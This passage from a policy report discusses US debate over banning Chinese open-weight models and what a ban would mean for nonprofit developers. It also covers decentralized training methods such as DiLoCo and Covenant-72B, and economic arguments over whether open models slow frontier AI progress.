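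By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) found in mid-October that the government had put no laboratory on the Entity List over alleged distillation (training a model on another model's answers). It was relying instead on bans on official purchases and on support for American open models. Some people wanted more of that support. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, for example, proposed a legal safe harbour for developers who release weights.

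A ban limited to Chinese models would hardly have affected American nonprofits, except those that built on such models. A general ban would have stopped Ai2 and EleutherAI from publishing any weights, while Chinese laboratories could have kept uploading theirs from abroad. It would also have conflicted with government spending, since the National Science Foundation was helping to pay for Ai2's models. Noncommercial developers did little to cause the debate, but a general ban would have left them no other way to do their work, whereas a company that could not publish weights could still have sold access to its models.

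### Training on computers pooled over the internet

Limits on computing are based on the assumption that anyone who trains a large model needs a data centre, which a government can find. Some developers are trying to train models without one by pooling computers in different places. This is difficult because in ordinary training every chip has to send its updates to the others after each step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, an update is about 20 gigabytes. Sending it takes 27 minutes over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

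In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method for training a model across groups of computers that communicate only occasionally. Each group trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps without contacting the others. The groups then average the changes to their copies and start again from the result. This can cut communication about five-hundredfold with little loss of quality. Later projects also compress the changes before sending them.

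In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, on computers on three continents. One of the largest such runs so far, Covenant-72B, followed in March 2026 with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens. The same formula as before gives roughly 5 × 10²³ operations for this run, about a thirteenth of what the Swiss universities used to train Apertus on a single public supercomputer. For now, therefore, a sponsor with a supercomputer is a better way for a noncommercial group to get a large model than pooling.

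Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the computing used in the largest pooled training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the leading companies' runs. The pooled runs were still about a thousand times smaller. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years. But the early growth started from tiny experiments, and as a network grows, it gets harder to find twenty times as many computers. Epoch thought pooled training was more likely to produce larger open models that trail the frontier than to catch up with it.

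Volunteers did some of the early work on spreading models across many people's computers. In 2022, members of BigScience built Petals, a program that let people run BLOOM by each lending a home computer to hold a few of its layers. The largest training runs of this kind now come mostly from start-ups, and the people who lent computers for Covenant-72B earned a cryptocurrency. If the method succeeds, it will weaken one of the few controls that remain after a public release, because governments would have much more trouble finding and stopping a training run spread over many owners and countries.

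### Do open models slow progress?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in July 2026 that open models slow AI progress because they reduce the return that companies can expect on their investment. For example, a company might spend $3 billion to train a model that earns $500 million a month, after running costs, until a free model matches it. If that takes a year, the company earns $6 billion and can pay for a larger successor. If it takes four months, the company earns $2 billion, which is $1 billion less than it spent on training.

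Some of the market evidence is consistent with this. Mozilla found that an open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a general index at 30% of the price. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a widespread fear that capable open models will turn AI into an interchangeable commodity, which would be "disastrous for frontier lab margins". Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

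But the same analysts put Anthropic's annual revenue at more than $65 billion, so customers still paid heavily for the best models even though free ones were only a few months behind. A shorter lead could also make companies hurry, since each would need its next model sooner to have anything to sell. Cheap open models also help many more people do AI research, which could offset some of the lost investment.

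Even if Ball is right, his argument barely changes the assessment of noncommercial groups. A free model cuts a company's returns only if customers would accept it in place of the paid one. GPT-J came close in 2021, when it matched a mid-sized model that OpenAI was selling, but customers today would not replace Claude Fable 5 with Olmo or Apertus. The pressure on prices comes from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Slower progress at the frontier also would not undo the spread of abilities already available in downloadable models.
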